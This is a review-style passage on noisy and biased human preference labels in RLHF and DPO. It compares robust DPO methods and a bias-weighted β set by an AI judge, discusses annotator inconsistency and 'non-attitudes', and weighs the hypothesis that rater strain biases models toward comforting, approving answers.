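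It is hard to say which robust method is the strongest, because each paper reports that its own does best or ties for best:

- *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Its method, which limits training updates that conflict with the model's current predictions, did best at every flip rate. Dr. DPO came second. rDPO and cDPO slowed the decline but still lost noticeably at higher rates, although random flips at a fixed rate are the kind of error that rDPO assumes.
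- *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) introduced FA-DPO and tested it on flips whose probability depended on the pair. FA-DPO did best, ROPO, cDPO and rDPO were moderately resilient, and plain DPO was among the methods that fell fastest.
- Luo and colleagues report that RW-DPO's results did not get worse as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. It matched the strongest recent method and beat plain DPO trained on the original labels, perhaps because those labels already contained errors.

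Across the tests, label errors harm plain DPO most, and a single correction for all labels helps only partly. The tests provide much less evidence about errors that many people share. If most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer, RW-DPO's first model will learn that preference, and the algorithm may then reverse the labels of the minority who chose correctly. FA-DPO could in principle learn that confident answers lead to wrong labels, but determining whether people overrate confidence or really want it requires evidence beyond the labels.

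### Lowering β for biased comparisons

Horter and colleagues get this evidence from an AI judge. The judge looks at each comparison and estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias led the annotator to the chosen response. The comparison then gets its own rationality parameter,

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where θ is the threshold at which β is one half and $k$ sets how sharply β changes around it. In their main experiment, $k$ was 30 and θ was 0.4. A label with a $D$ of 0.3 has a β of 0.95 and counts almost fully, while one with a $D$ of 0.5 has a β of 0.05 and hardly counts.

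The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, CogBias (about 29,000 questions) and BRU (205 questions). Each question has one biased and one unbiased answer. No human annotators took part. For every question, the training data contained three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the unbiased answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune the language model Mistral-7B.

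With the judge's help, the model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time on CogBias and 49.2% on BRU. With a fixed β, the figures were about 2% and 10%. Before any of this training, the model had managed 42.4% on CogBias, so learning from the biased labels without protection nearly wiped out its correct answers. On CogBias, the researchers also varied the mixture of labels (2,900 test questions, ten answers to each):

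| Unbiased to biased labels | Fixed β = 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A low β can't reverse a biased label, so the improvement has to come from the unbiased labels. With the values above, three biased labels at a β of 0.05 have a combined weight of 0.15, so the one unbiased label, at 0.95, outweighs them. If every annotator had fallen for the bias, there would have been no correct label to give more weight to. When Horter and colleagues had the judge rate only the question, without the annotator's chosen answer, the unbiased rate on BRU fell to 9.4% because correct and biased labels then counted equally.

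The results therefore depend mainly on the judge. The unbiased rate rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. The comparison methods used fixed or random values of β. A reward model trained on the judge's own choices would have been a more informative comparison, because it would have shown whether the human labels add anything once such a judge is available.

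The method also needs some correct answers. On CogBias, the judge was systematically wrong about some biases, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each of the 29 biases, 580 in total, to decide whether to reverse the judge's scores for that bias. They also chose $k$ and θ using questions with known answers. A company that asks annotators which of two poems is better has no such answers, and may not know which biases to look for.

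The BRU result is weaker because its test had only 21 questions. The improvement of about 8 percentage points over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Real annotators would probably also vary more than the simulated ones, which favoured the biased answer in the same proportion on every question.

### Are the labels preferences at all?

Horter and colleagues assume that people have a true preference, which bias distorts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotators have no true preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which some people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, or interpret a word such as "helpful" in different ways.

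In two datasets where annotators gave scores from 0 to 100, the same person sometimes scored identical or equivalent items very differently. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across 281 ratings of such equivalent pairs, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

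Filtering out inconsistent annotators reportedly changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The inconsistent annotators' harm ratings were also 13 points lower on average, so their influence would push a model toward leniency.

However, the 18.6% figure may overstate the effect of filtering. The detailed results describe a simulation that drew five annotators per request. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from consistent ones changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from inconsistent ones changed it for 11. If the 18.6% figure combines both sets of changes, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes would be due to chance, because each request received only five votes.

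The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as violence, with how much they vary across themes. But requests about violence differ in severity, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones will have more varied ratings than one who scores them all at 90, and may look less consistent. That could explain why the "inconsistent" annotators seemed more lenient.

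Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the opposing view that such noise averages out at scale. This is largely true of truly random answers. If a third of annotators guess, about 17% of all labels are wrong on average, and collecting about 2.25 times as many labels compensates for the errors. When nobody prefers either of two greetings, random labels are even correct in aggregate, because they teach the reward model to score the greetings equally.

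Averaging doesn't remove errors that most annotators share, such as calling a request harmful because it contains an alarming word. The reactor example could be one of these errors, but one person's two ratings can't show whether others reacted the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model. Their simplest recommendation is to show annotators some pairs twice. Repeating 5% of the pairs would add about 5% to the cost and reveal which annotators answer at random, but not which ones share a bias.

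Asking people to explain their choices seems to be a poor alternative, because even a convincing explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people chose between AI responses and then had to justify their choices, but in 200 cases the screen showed the response they had rejected. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Their original choices could still have been sound, so this doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong.

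### Could working conditions shift the labels?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests another cause of shared errors. Some data workers spend long shifts reading about violence, abuse or suicide. The hypothesis is that sustained strain leads them to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval, and that language models learn this preference. There is no direct evidence for this yet. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderators, whose work may differ from comparing chatbot responses.

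Their calculation shows why a small effect could still matter. If a share $f$ of labels come from annotators under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by $\delta$, then the overall chance of choosing it rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and a reward model fitted to these labels gives the comforting response a reward 0.12 higher. If the KL penalty has weight $\lambda = 0.1$, training with this reward multiplies the odds of the comforting response by 3.3.

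Adding annotators won't remove the shift if they work under the same conditions. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much information as 48 people working independently. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for this kind of work.

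Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that anyone could run on a public model. It would collect five responses to each of 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others factual. It would then measure how quickly and strongly the responses offer approval and how often they suggest practical help. A model affected by strained annotators should be unusually approving on the distressing prompts but not on the factual ones.

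A company that wanted its chatbot to be comforting could also produce this pattern, so the audit can't establish the cause. A more direct test would need the annotators' work records. A company could show annotators the same pairs of responses at the start and end of ordinary shifts, only some of which involve distressing material, and check whether their preferences move towards the comforting responses only after the distressing shifts.
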